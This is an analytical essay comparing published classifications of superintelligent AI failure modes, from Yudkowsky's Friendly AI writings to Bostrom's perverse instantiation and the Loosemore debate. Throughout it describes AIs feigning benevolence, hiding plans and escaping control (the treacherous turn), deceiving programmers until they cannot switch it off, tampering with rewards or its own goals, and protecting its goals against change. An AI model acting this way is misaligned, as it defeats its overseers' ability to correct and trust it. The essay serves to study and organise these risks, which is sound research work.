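# Published classifications of how superintelligent AI could fail, compared

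## What a classification of AI failures sorts, and how to judge one

Since 2001, researchers have published many taxonomies, typologies, maps and tables of the ways in which very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could go wrong. The items they classify are called failure modes. The EA Forum glossary entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines a failure mode narrowly, as a way in which a project to develop machine superintelligence may fail. Other authors also apply the term to weaker systems.

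Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), give two reasons for classifying the dangers. The first is that researchers need a list of the dangers before they can compare how probable each one is. The second is that some risks become "orphaned", meaning that an author mentions them but they drop out of scientific discussion because of fashion or quarrels between research groups.

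Every scheme has a dividing question that determines which class a case belongs to, such as "What is wrong with the AI's goal?" or "Whose actions led to the harm?" Most of the schemes share a small vocabulary, and the early ones also share a basic scenario.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces the usual wording to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A system that outdid the best physicists, programmers and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

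An intelligence explosion is a fast rise in an AI's ability caused by the AI improving itself or its successors. Burden and colleagues recount the argument for it that the mathematician I. J. Good gave in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can in turn build one better still.

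A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an AI might also seek money, computers and its own survival, but only as means to the count. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent AI could want only to count sand. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because an agent that still exists and has resources can more easily reach almost any goal.

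A singleton is a single agent or body that makes the top-level decisions for the whole world. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as possible examples. The term is neutral, since a good singleton could end arms races while a bad one would bring down a whole civilization, with no rival state left to overtake it or offer refuge.

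The usual way for an AI to become a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Historical examples are hard to identify. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men brought down empires. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies were largely responsible. The same reader suggested the early American monopoly on atomic bombs, and someone replied that the Soviet Union had already survived far worse losses than a few cities. The readers disagreed about how to recognise a case, though none disputed the definition. The same problem arises with almost every class in every scheme.

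Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gathered most of these ideas, added the treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while weak acts against its makers once it is strong enough. For example, an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy might at first be able to do so only by being useful. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

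*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines the last term, existential risk, as a threat that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Human extinction qualifies, but on Bostrom's account a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan does not, because humanity as a whole would recover.

Authors differ on what counts as failure. Turchin and Denkenberger include only human extinction or the end of civilization. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, leave "catastrophe" almost undefined, but stipulate that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself one. Their model therefore would not count a superintelligence that ruled well forever as a failure. They concede that the stipulation is contestable.

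### The baseline story

Most early schemes assume roughly the same course of events. Barrett and Baum give it in five steps:

1. Humans create a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own software or hardware.
2. The seed AI does so, and a run of ever more intelligent AIs follows (the "takeoff").
3. One or more superintelligences result.
4. They gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
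5. They use it to cause a major global catastrophe.

The AI's deception and escape come between the takeoff and the catastrophe. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a phase of covert preparation in which the AI settles on a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if it needs to, escapes human control. It acts openly only after this phase, perhaps by killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. Turchin and Denkenberger use this story as their baseline and add separate stages for an AI that has turned against its makers but remains confined, and for one that has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over. In the usual version, a single AI pulls so far ahead of the others that it becomes a singleton, and its final goal then determines what happens to the world.

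Critics have disputed several of the links. Katja Grace asked the reading group why anyone should expect reinvested intelligence to produce an abrupt explosion when reinvested money yields steady growth. One answer was that an AI redesigning its own mind would open a new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, steady from the inside, would look explosive to a premodern society. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. *Superintelligence 12*, another of the group's summaries, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objects that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection. Pinker's premise is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, but it does not answer the instrumental argument, in which the sand-counter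 seizes resources because they help it count, even if it has no urge to dominate anyone.

The more awkward problem for classification is that the baseline story leaves out some kinds of failure. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. No algorithm had improved itself, deceived anyone or sought control. A scheme built on the baseline story has no natural category for a larger event of this kind.

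### What gets sorted

Two schemes can put the same case in different classes without contradicting each other, because they may be sorting different things. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. Barrett and Baum arrange events and conditions. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts outcomes. Critch and Russell sort harms to society by the conduct of the people behind the technology, which is a kind of cause.

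Different classifications can sort the same event differently without contradicting each other, as an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper shows. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this among the sudden extinctions. Under Yampolskiy's classification, it is a mistake by the builders. Under Critch and Russell's, its category depends on what the builders expected their machine to do to the world.

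Some apparent disputes disappear once it is clear what each classification sorts, but not all do. Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's scheme for leaving cases out because it assumes that a system's creators share a unified intention, which may not exist when several AIs built for different purposes interact. The criticism holds for groups of AIs that are dangerous together but safe apart, since Yampolskiy includes them and places them in a class meant for a system that went wrong by itself. If the scheme covered only single systems, leaving out such interactions would be a limit of scope rather than an error.

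The main schemes also include those in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Others are in Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety.

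| Scheme | Year | Dividing question |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001, 2008 | What is wrong with the design of the goal? |
| Bostrom | 2002 | What does humanity lose? |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | How does a goal go wrong in a powerful agent? |
| Yampolskiy | 2015 | Where does the danger enter, and when? |
| Barrett and Baum | 2016 | By what route does catastrophe come about? |
| Sotala | 2018 | By what route does an AI gain the power to do harm? |
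| Turchin and Denkenberger | 2018 | How powerful is the AI, and who acts? |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2022 | How does training fail? |
| Critch and Russell | 2023 | Whose actions led to the harm, and did they mean it? |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | Which human or social cause lies behind the harm? |

### Lists, grids, trees and variables

The simplest form of classification is a flat list. Computer security used such lists for a long time, and *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) explains their shortcomings. Published lists of attacks had 24, 39 and 96 terms. The terms overlapped (a virus can contain a logic bomb, and both were on the lists), and a list doesn't show how its entries relate to one another. But a list is easy to extend, which is an advantage in a young field.

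A grid crosses two questions, so that each cell stands for a pair of answers. Yampolskiy's grid has eight cells. Turchin and Denkenberger's has eight rows and ten columns, and most of its cells are empty. A grid is useful mainly because its empty cells prompt people to look for cases nobody has thought of, and Turchin and Denkenberger say they found several overlooked risks this way. But a cell may also be empty because the combination is impossible, and a grid cannot show which explanation is correct.

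Decision trees and fault trees look alike on the page but are read differently. In a decision tree, such as Critch and Russell's, the reader answers a series of yes-or-no questions and arrives at exactly one class. A fault tree, which Barrett and Baum borrow from nuclear safety and other engineering fields, starts from the disaster and works down through the events and conditions that could combine to produce it, joined by AND, OR and NOT. Their tree has six conditions joined by AND near the top, including that containment fails and that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, and a catastrophe needs all six. The fault tree therefore shows what had to go wrong together and where blocking a single condition would have been enough to prevent the catastrophe, rather than assigning a case to one of the six branches.

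The remaining form is a set of variables that an analyst can combine freely. Howard and Longstaff describe one such scheme, by Landwehr and colleagues, which classifies software flaws by how the flaw got into the program, when in the program's life it got in, and which part of the system it is in. A grid is the special case with two variables. Each additional variable makes the description more detailed and multiplies the number of classes. Three variables with five values each give 125 combinations.

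### Five tests

Howard and Longstaff say the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, accepted and useful. For schemes of AI failure, acceptance can be dropped because it depends as much on the field as on the scheme, and "unambiguous" and "repeatable" can be merged because they mean much the same in practice. A fifth test is worth adding to the remaining four: whether the scheme divides cases by the same question throughout. Failing this test causes many of the failures on the other four.

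1. Does each case fall into one class only?
2. Does every case have a class?
3. Does the scheme put one question throughout?
4. Would two people sort the same case alike?
5. Does the class tell anyone what to do?

Categories often overlap, as authors admit. Yampolskiy writes that most of the problems in his grid could go in several cells, and that he put each in the most likely one. Overlap is less of a problem in a checklist than in a scheme for counting incidents.

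A catch-all entry is an easy way to make a classification complete. Bostrom includes one for "something unforeseen", which is sensible advice to the reader but doesn't describe the failures it covers. Critch and Russell's classification is logically complete because it is a tree of yes-or-no questions, yet they still describe one of their six types as a hedge in case the other five leave something out. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a reader felt that there were catastrophic failures beyond the classes in Bostrom's book and proposed a longer division. No superintelligence has failed yet, so nobody can check these classifications for gaps against a record of cases, as Howard and Longstaff could check theirs against nine years of reported internet incidents.

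The categories in the security lists overlap because they answer different questions. One list includes "viruses and worms", which are a kind of program, "password sniffing", which is something an attacker does, and "denial-of-service", which is a result. A single attack can fit all three categories.

People are less likely to agree on how to sort a failure when a class depends on a value judgement or on someone's state of mind. Yampolskiy points out that people in the West might call an AI malevolent if the Islamic State built it to enforce Sharia law, even if it worked exactly as designed, and that the Islamic State might say the same of an AI the West built to enforce liberal democracy. Sorting failures by what an AI's makers expected requires evidence that the makers may have good reason not to supply.

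A scheme could pass all four of these tests and still be useless. Critch and Russell imagine sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every risk and gives two classes that never overlap. They argue that a taxonomy is useful only so far as it helps people find new risks or helpful interventions. Turchin and Denkenberger defend their two questions on that ground: the AI's power indicates how much time remains to prepare, and the identity of the actor indicates whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. Howard and Longstaff expect any satisfactory taxonomy to fall short somewhere, because it only approximates reality. Usefulness deserves the most weight, so a scheme that leads people to the right safeguard is better than a tidier one that doesn't.

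## Failures of goal design in the Friendly AI writings

Yudkowsky's first scheme for classifying failures appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which describes a design for a benevolent superintelligence at nearly book length. He marked possible failures of the design "FoF", for "failure of Friendliness", as they came up in the text, without a table or diagram.

"Friendly AI" meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capital F marks a technical term for behaviour that a person would call friendly, however the builders produce it. They need not copy the human instinct for friendship. A failure of Friendliness is a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to act in an unFriendly way, perhaps because of an error in its goals or a false belief about the world. The failure is catastrophic if it makes the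 AI abandon Friendliness as a goal.

Yudkowsky called a final goal a "supergoal" and anything wanted as a means to it a "subgoal". In the idealised version of his design, the AI scores each possible state of the world, *w*, by how far it fulfils each final goal, multiplied by the weight of that goal. The desirability of an action, *a*, is the average of those scores over all the states it might lead to:

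desirability(*a*) = Σ*w* P(*w* | *a*) × Σ*i* weight*i* × fulfilment*i*(*w*)

The formula contains no subgoals. A real system could not compute the whole sum, so it would plan with subgoals and look only a limited way ahead. Most of the labelled failures come from these shortcuts.

### Mistakes, stomped goals and wireheading

The mildest failure is the non-malicious mistake, in which the AI's goals are intact but it fails to achieve them because it has a fact wrong or has not thought far enough ahead. To avoid dropping a refrigerator on someone, it has to know that heavy objects fall and that blows injure people, and that pushing a refrigerator out of a third-storey window needs more checking than opening a bottle of Coke. Yudkowsky used the term "predictive horizon" for the range of consequences that an AI checks. In a related failure, "autonomic blindness", the AI does something large through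 many tiny acts, none of them big enough to trigger a check. For example, a million small decisions might each alter one block of memory.

Yudkowsky found mistakes by an AI that still wants to be Friendly the least frightening, because the AI will trace the cause and correct it. He also expected these mistakes to become rarer as the AI becomes more intelligent. Programmers should meet a hundred innocent mistakes before one that counts as a failure of Friendliness, several dozen unrecoverable crashes before a catastrophic failure, and several dozen blatant catastrophic failures before one that passes unnoticed in the source code. So if nobody has ever seen a mistake cause a catastrophic failure, the programmers can be fairly confident that none has done so, though Yudkowsky added that they still cannot relax.

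Yudkowsky then reversed each reassurance to get what he called the Nightmare Scenario. A young AI that can modify itself makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system, and the programmers miss it. The AI is not yet intelligent enough to find such errors in its own code, but by the time the effects appear, it is intelligent enough to hide them. In Bostrom's later terms, this would be the beginning of a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky used the scenario to look for safeguards, such as better error detection and a complete record of everything that goes into the AI.

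The ordering argument is reasonable for ordinary bugs, which turn up more or less at random. But it holds only if the AI remains too weak to do much damage while it goes through dozens of catastrophic failures. It also applies poorly to an error that has no visible effect until the AI is powerful, because earlier crashes would not reveal it.

In a subgoal stomp, the AI pursues a means in a way that ruins the end it was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky's example, a year before Bostrom's, is the AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem, in this case the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He gave two ways this could happen:

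- The AI has the right final goals but too short a predictive horizon, so it never works out that people would object. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because an AI able to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice the harm.
- The programmers make the proof itself a final goal, although for them it was only ever a means. The AI then lacks the context that made the proof worth having, including the need for someone to be alive to read it.

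Greater intelligence helps in the first case but makes the second worse. Yudkowsky saw that many different final goals would favour converting all available matter, even for a tiny gain, unless the goals also gave weight to what already existed. This is an early form of the instrumental convergence thesis. He did not think it was a fatal problem for Friendly AI, because a shared subgoal cannot by itself override a final goal that forbids it.

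He also doubted that a habit could become a goal in its own right. In his example, a programmer asks the AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen". The habit of saying "six" no longer gives the right time, but an AI that understood this would want to correct it.

Wireheading takes its name from the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres. A wireheaded AI pursues the signal of success instead of success itself. Yudkowsky argued against a version in which the AI keeps a counter of goals achieved, decides that its real goal is to increase the counter, and consumes whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. He objected that if a sign of success always displaces success, then the AI's belief about the counter should displace the counter, and so on without end. His more important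 reply was that an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. If its goal is to help people, it will try to avoid a future in which it has a huge number on its counter and helps nobody.

Something like wireheading had already happened in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. Eurisko wrote and revised its own rules of thumb and gave each a score. One new rule quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's group found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. They finally put a small part of the code where the program could not change it. Eurisko also wrote a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that rule was one of the first it deleted.

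Yudkowsky accepted Lenat's protected code as a temporary measure for a young AI. He argued that the AI should later be able to predict that tampering with its goals would defeat them. This is a good answer for an AI that foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its present goals. Eurisko did neither, and a system trained only to maximize reward may have no other goal that tampering would defeat.

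The scheme's categories overlap badly. Yudkowsky listed wireheading, habituation and autonomic blindness as possible kinds of subgoal stomp, but elsewhere he treated wireheading and habituation as non-malicious mistakes. A designer looking for flaws can tolerate this overlap, but two people trying to classify the same accident would do better to ask whether the AI's final goals were still right when it happened, since the answer determines whether a more intelligent AI would be safer.

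### The joke table of 2003

In October 2003 Yudkowsky posted the *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* to a mailing list. It parodies the "critical failure tables" that players of some tabletop role-playing games consult after an especially bad roll. Players whose characters have botched the construction of a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice and add them up, which gives 28 possible outcomes, numbered 3 to 30. The most likely totals are 16 and 17, at 7.5 per cent each. On a 16, the AI explodes and injures anyone within 30 metres. On a 17, it announces that its tiny machines will spread through the Earth in seven minutes, but after seven minutes nothing happens.

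About twenty of the entries are near misses, in which the AI has absorbed much of what people value and got one part wrong:

- Sometimes the mistake is about whose wishes count. The AI follows the will of the majority but gives votes to animals, plants and complex machines (5), or it holds a perfectly fair lottery to choose an absolute ruler of the world (13).
- In other entries the AI copies a human trait too faithfully. It becomes a practical joker (12) or falls in love with everyone (21).
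- It may grant wishes in an exasperating way, for example only after a 30-day review and a $25 application fee (27).
- In one entry it refuses to hurt anybody, whatever they have done, and punishes disruptive behaviour with tickling and extra homework (26).

None of the outcomes in the table involves an AI turning the planet into computing hardware. Some would be funny for a day but dreadful if they were permanent. An AI indifferent to people would never reach most of them, because it would have no interest in people's votes, jokes or wishes. The table therefore covers AIs whose final goals are nearly right, which the 2001 labels barely touch.

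In entry 22, the AI turns out to have been conscious throughout its development, and what its programmers took for simple negative feedback was unbearable suffering. Every person it imagined while learning about society was also real, if simple, and died when it stopped imagining them. There were a thousand times as many of these people as all the humans who had ever lived. The entry ends, "Aside from that, everything worked fine." Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called this kind of harm "mind crime". The entry is hard to classify by what is wrong with the AI's goal, because the goal may be faultless and the harm may lie entirely in how its makers trained it and how it thinks.

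### Philosophical and technical failure

Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an email that he could not think of any particular positive proposal from *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, though some of its criticisms of other methods held up. By then he was drafting a simpler scheme for a book on global catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky (2008) divided failures of attempted Friendly AI into two "informal fuzzy categories", which can occur in the same project. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so even success would not benefit humanity. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its builders think it does.

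His example of philosophical failure is an AI programmed to bring about communism, though he meant the point to apply to anyone's favourite political system. He argued that the early communists were idealists who wrongly expected the system to make people happier and shorten their working hours. An AI can correct a wrong prediction if its programmers have taught it to reason from evidence. Programmers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could still build an AI that discovered otherwise. But if programmers build in the political system itself, the AI has no reason to give it up when the prediction fails. This is the second route to a subgoal stomp on a larger scale, since the programmers again give the AI a means as if it were an end.

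Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them. Yudkowsky imagined a recogniser that had learned from pictures of smiling and frowning people but also counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that valued whatever this recogniser accepted might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

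*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a later blog post, gives the reasoning in more detail, using the example of black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for recognising smiles must accept or reject each one, which makes 2^N possible rules. Each new labelled image rules out half of those that remain, so after *n* labelled images, 2^(N − *n*) rules still fit every example. Some accept microscopic smiley faces and some do not. If the training set contains no such faces, it cannot favour either kind of rule, and the choice depends on how the system generalises.

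The timing makes this failure dangerous. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work as intended. Once it can manufacture smiley faces by the trillion, it no longer needs people. The programmers might therefore see no failures at all during development, a case the ordering argument of 2001 cannot handle. A commenter under *Magical Categories* argued that an AI could get very few smiles from its programmers compared with the number it could manufacture later, so an AI that understood its position would behave well mainly to deceive them, turning a technical failure into a treacherous turn. Researchers now usually call the failure to generalise as intended goal misgeneralisation.

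Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a well-known story. The US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set and test it on the rest. The network classifies every test photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tries it on other pictures, it does no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

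The story may not be true. Yudkowsky wrote in the chapter that he could find no first-hand report of it. In a critical reply published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen called the story apocryphal and remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier. The story is therefore not evidence of how often such failures happen, but the count of possible rules does not depend on it.

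Allen complained more broadly that the two categories are hard to fault but give no practical advice, like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He expected different ways of building AI to fail differently, and the risks from self-driving cars to differ from those of military robots. His criticism of the scheme's usefulness is fair, because a builder who knows that a failure is technical knows to test the system in new conditions, but not which conditions to try.

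### The dispute with Hibbard

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face. He also said Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from reward, with one primitive kind of neural network.

In the 2006 email, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. But a system can notice that two pictures differ and still not sort them the way a person would want. A photograph of a tank on a cloudy day doesn't show whether it is meant as an example of a tank or of a cloudy day. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have used the same photographs and labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have looked stupid. Yudkowsky wrote that a network the size of a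 planet would have failed in the same way.

Yudkowsky's logic was stronger in this exchange, because a system cannot tell from intelligence alone which of many rules its makers had in mind. But his argument shows only that a wrong rule can fit the examples, and Hibbard could fairly ask how likely a good learning system is to settle on one. Hibbard's 2004 version had also replaced hard-wired recognition with two layers. People's agreement would keep refining the AI's idea of happiness, and happiness would reward its behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might then make tiny loudspeakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

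In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. His later papers had proposed that the AI should value the long-term life satisfaction of every other intelligent mind. He now accepted that such an AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy, and he described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that others had already identified. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot.

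Yudkowsky conceded in the chapter that the border between technical and philosophical failure is thin. An AI whose recogniser works perfectly can still make people really satisfied by changing what satisfies them, and this case is hard to classify. It could be called a technical failure, since the system does something its designer did not foresee, or a philosophical one, since satisfaction by any means was the wrong target. *Magical Categories* ends with a similar case, in which the AI learns exactly what Hibbard would call a smile and then wires human faces into permanent smiles.

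### One careful project

Hibbard's earlier objection concerned politics rather than learning. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that Yudkowsky's institute had left politics out. Researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar ones, and the owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force regulation that protected everyone else. *Creating Friendly AI* had instead predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects attracting the researchers best able to handle the problem.

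Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. He argued that a company trying to build a superintelligence devoted to its profits would get something that did not do what the company thought it had asked for, so people fighting over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that anyone who did know how to give an AI values could give it values that represented humanity fairly.

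He then listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics. They included the ideas that AIs are tools that amplify their users' aims, that everyone's AI improves at about the same rate with no "first" one, and that officials could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. He allowed that Hibbard's concerns might be "ordinary politics" for programs that had large social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves.

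The disagreement therefore depends mostly on two predictions. If one AI suddenly pulls far ahead and almost nobody knows how to give it goals, the owner's competence matters much more than the owner's intentions. Those intentions matter a great deal if many AIs improve together and do roughly what their owners ask. Hibbard was right that wealthy organisations would own the largest systems. They could still lose control of what they built, as Yudkowsky claimed, but their ownership makes a scheme that ignores owners harder to defend.

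Both of Yudkowsky's schemes assume a single project that is trying to do good. A failure of Friendliness happens to an "otherwise Friendly" AI, and the 2008 categories cover attempts at Friendly AI. Neither scheme includes misuse, in which someone gives an AI cruel goals and it carries them out. The 2008 chapter also describes a danger outside its two categories, in which people build a powerful AI without caring much what it does because they don't believe it could hurt them.

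The schemes also leave out rivalry between projects. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that humans must take risks to keep up with other humans who do, whereas an AI unsure of its judgement could put off acting for weeks or even years. A project with a competitor a month behind could not easily allow that delay. The schemes do not address harm that arises between AIs either. Nobody could have foreseen the flash crash of 2010, for example, by inspecting each trading algorithm's goal separately. Yudkowsky did imagine communities of Friendly AIs, but assumed they would share the same goals.

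## Bostrom's three malignant failure modes

Chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also concerns a single project whose members may mean well. Bostrom calls most of the ways such a project can fail "benign". For example, it may run out of money, or its seed AI may never become superintelligent. A "malignant" failure causes an existential catastrophe, which leaves no opportunity to try again. A project has to get most things right before its AI is powerful enough to do that much damage.

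In *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace compares two ways a satellite navigation device can go wrong. It gives competent directions to the wrong place if the driver types in the wrong address, but it probably does nothing if someone crosses the wires inside. A malignant failure is like the wrong address, because the system works, but towards something its makers did not want.

Bostrom thought early success would also hide the danger. He imagined decades in which driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, leading people to conclude that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion holds for weak systems but fails for one strong enough to make a treacherous turn. Grace's reading group discussed whether researchers could get their second try in a simulated world. One reader suggested nesting simulations so that the AI would never know whether it had reached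 the real world. Another replied that the AI could test the physics, because simulated light stops after a finite number of reflections between two mirrors. Someone else pointed out that this test would work only if the AI already knew how real light behaves.

### Perverse instantiation

Perverse instantiation means satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats what its programmers intended. Bostrom's main example begins with programmers who give a superintelligence the final goal "Make us smile". They expect it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles, which achieves the goal more fully than jokes could.

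If the programmers add the words "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They could ask for happiness instead, but they would have to define it in code, which Bostrom considers a hard problem. Even if they managed that, the AI could implant electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Or it could copy their minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it forever. Giving the AI a conscience doesn't help either, because if its final goal is to avoid feeling guilty, it can remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

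Each patch blocks only the method the programmers have just thought of. One of Grace's readers pointed to computer scientist Stuart Russell's mathematical description of the problem. Suppose a system can change *n* features of the world, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. It will often push the other *n* − *k* features to extreme values if that raises the objective at all. "Make us smile" depends on the position of people's faces and ignores whether they can still eat or speak. A patch makes the objective depend on one or two more features, but the rest may include some that no programmer has considered.

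Bostrom therefore thinks people should worry even about a goal for which nobody can find a perverse instantiation, because a superintelligence might find one. In a note he tentatively suggests a rule: anyone who has been certain *N* times that a system was safe, and was wrong each time, should put the chance that the next one is safe no higher than 1/(*N* + 1). Programmers who had trusted "Make us smile", the clause about muscles and then "Make us happy" would give their fourth attempt at most a one in four chance of being safe. This is too harsh if they have learned why the first three attempts failed, but sensible if they just keep adding clauses.

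Stories about genies and King Midas illustrate what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. But a reader noted that a genie often twists a wish on purpose, to teach the wisher a lesson, while Bostrom's AI violates people's unstated wishes only as a side effect.

Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence may well know what its programmers meant. But its final goal is to make people happy, which doesn't include doing what the programmers intended when they wrote the code. Their intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal. Understanding them could even make the AI more dangerous, because it could pretend to share them until nobody could switch it off.

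### Loosemore's objection

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that such scenarios contradict themselves. His targets included the smiley-face argument and a warning from Yudkowsky's institute that an AI told to maximize happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars. The "nanny" of the title is an AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip for their own good.

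Loosemore argues that any superintelligence would know that its information can be out of date, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers protest that the drip is a terrible mistake, they give it strong evidence that its reasoning has failed. The scenario works only if the AI disregards this evidence and treats its own conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no coherent intelligence could hold it.

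Loosemore traces the doctrine to one style of design, in which an AI stores knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by logic, and chooses whatever scores highest against a list of goals. He prefers a "swarm relaxation" design, in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its values would be spread across the whole system, so one badly worded goal could not ruin everything. He counted no working general intelligences of the logical kind, and he classed the roughly seven billion human beings as the swarm kind.

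Bostrom's answer to the earlier objection also works here. If the nanny's final goal is a certain measure of happiness, it may have worked out correctly that the drip scores highest on that measure. It can learn from the protest what the programmers wanted, and accept this as a fact, without being motivated to act on it. Loosemore quotes a similar reply that Yudkowsky made to Hibbard in 2011. Yudkowsky thought such critics were imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent with decent motives of its own that reads its code as instructions and corrects the programmers' mistakes.

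Loosemore answers that no ghost is needed, because another part of the program could compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with people before acting would rewire them before it checks.

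Whether Yudkowsky or Loosemore is right depends on how the programmers write the check. If approval is a quantity to maximize, Yudkowsky is right, and rewiring is an effective way to get more of it. If the check is a rule that the AI must ask first and obey the answer, Loosemore is right that rewiring breaks the rule. Someone would still have to define "ask" well enough that the AI could not phrase its question to guarantee a yes.

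Loosemore's charge of contradiction fails because he treats an unwelcome goal as a false belief. His complaint about design has lasted better, since today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, which are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine. But the smile recogniser in Yudkowsky's example was also a neural network, so a neural network design does not by itself keep a system from learning the wrong thing. Loosemore's most optimistic claim, that even a badly designed logical AI would rebuild itself as a safe one, is his weakest. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones.

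### Infrastructure profusion

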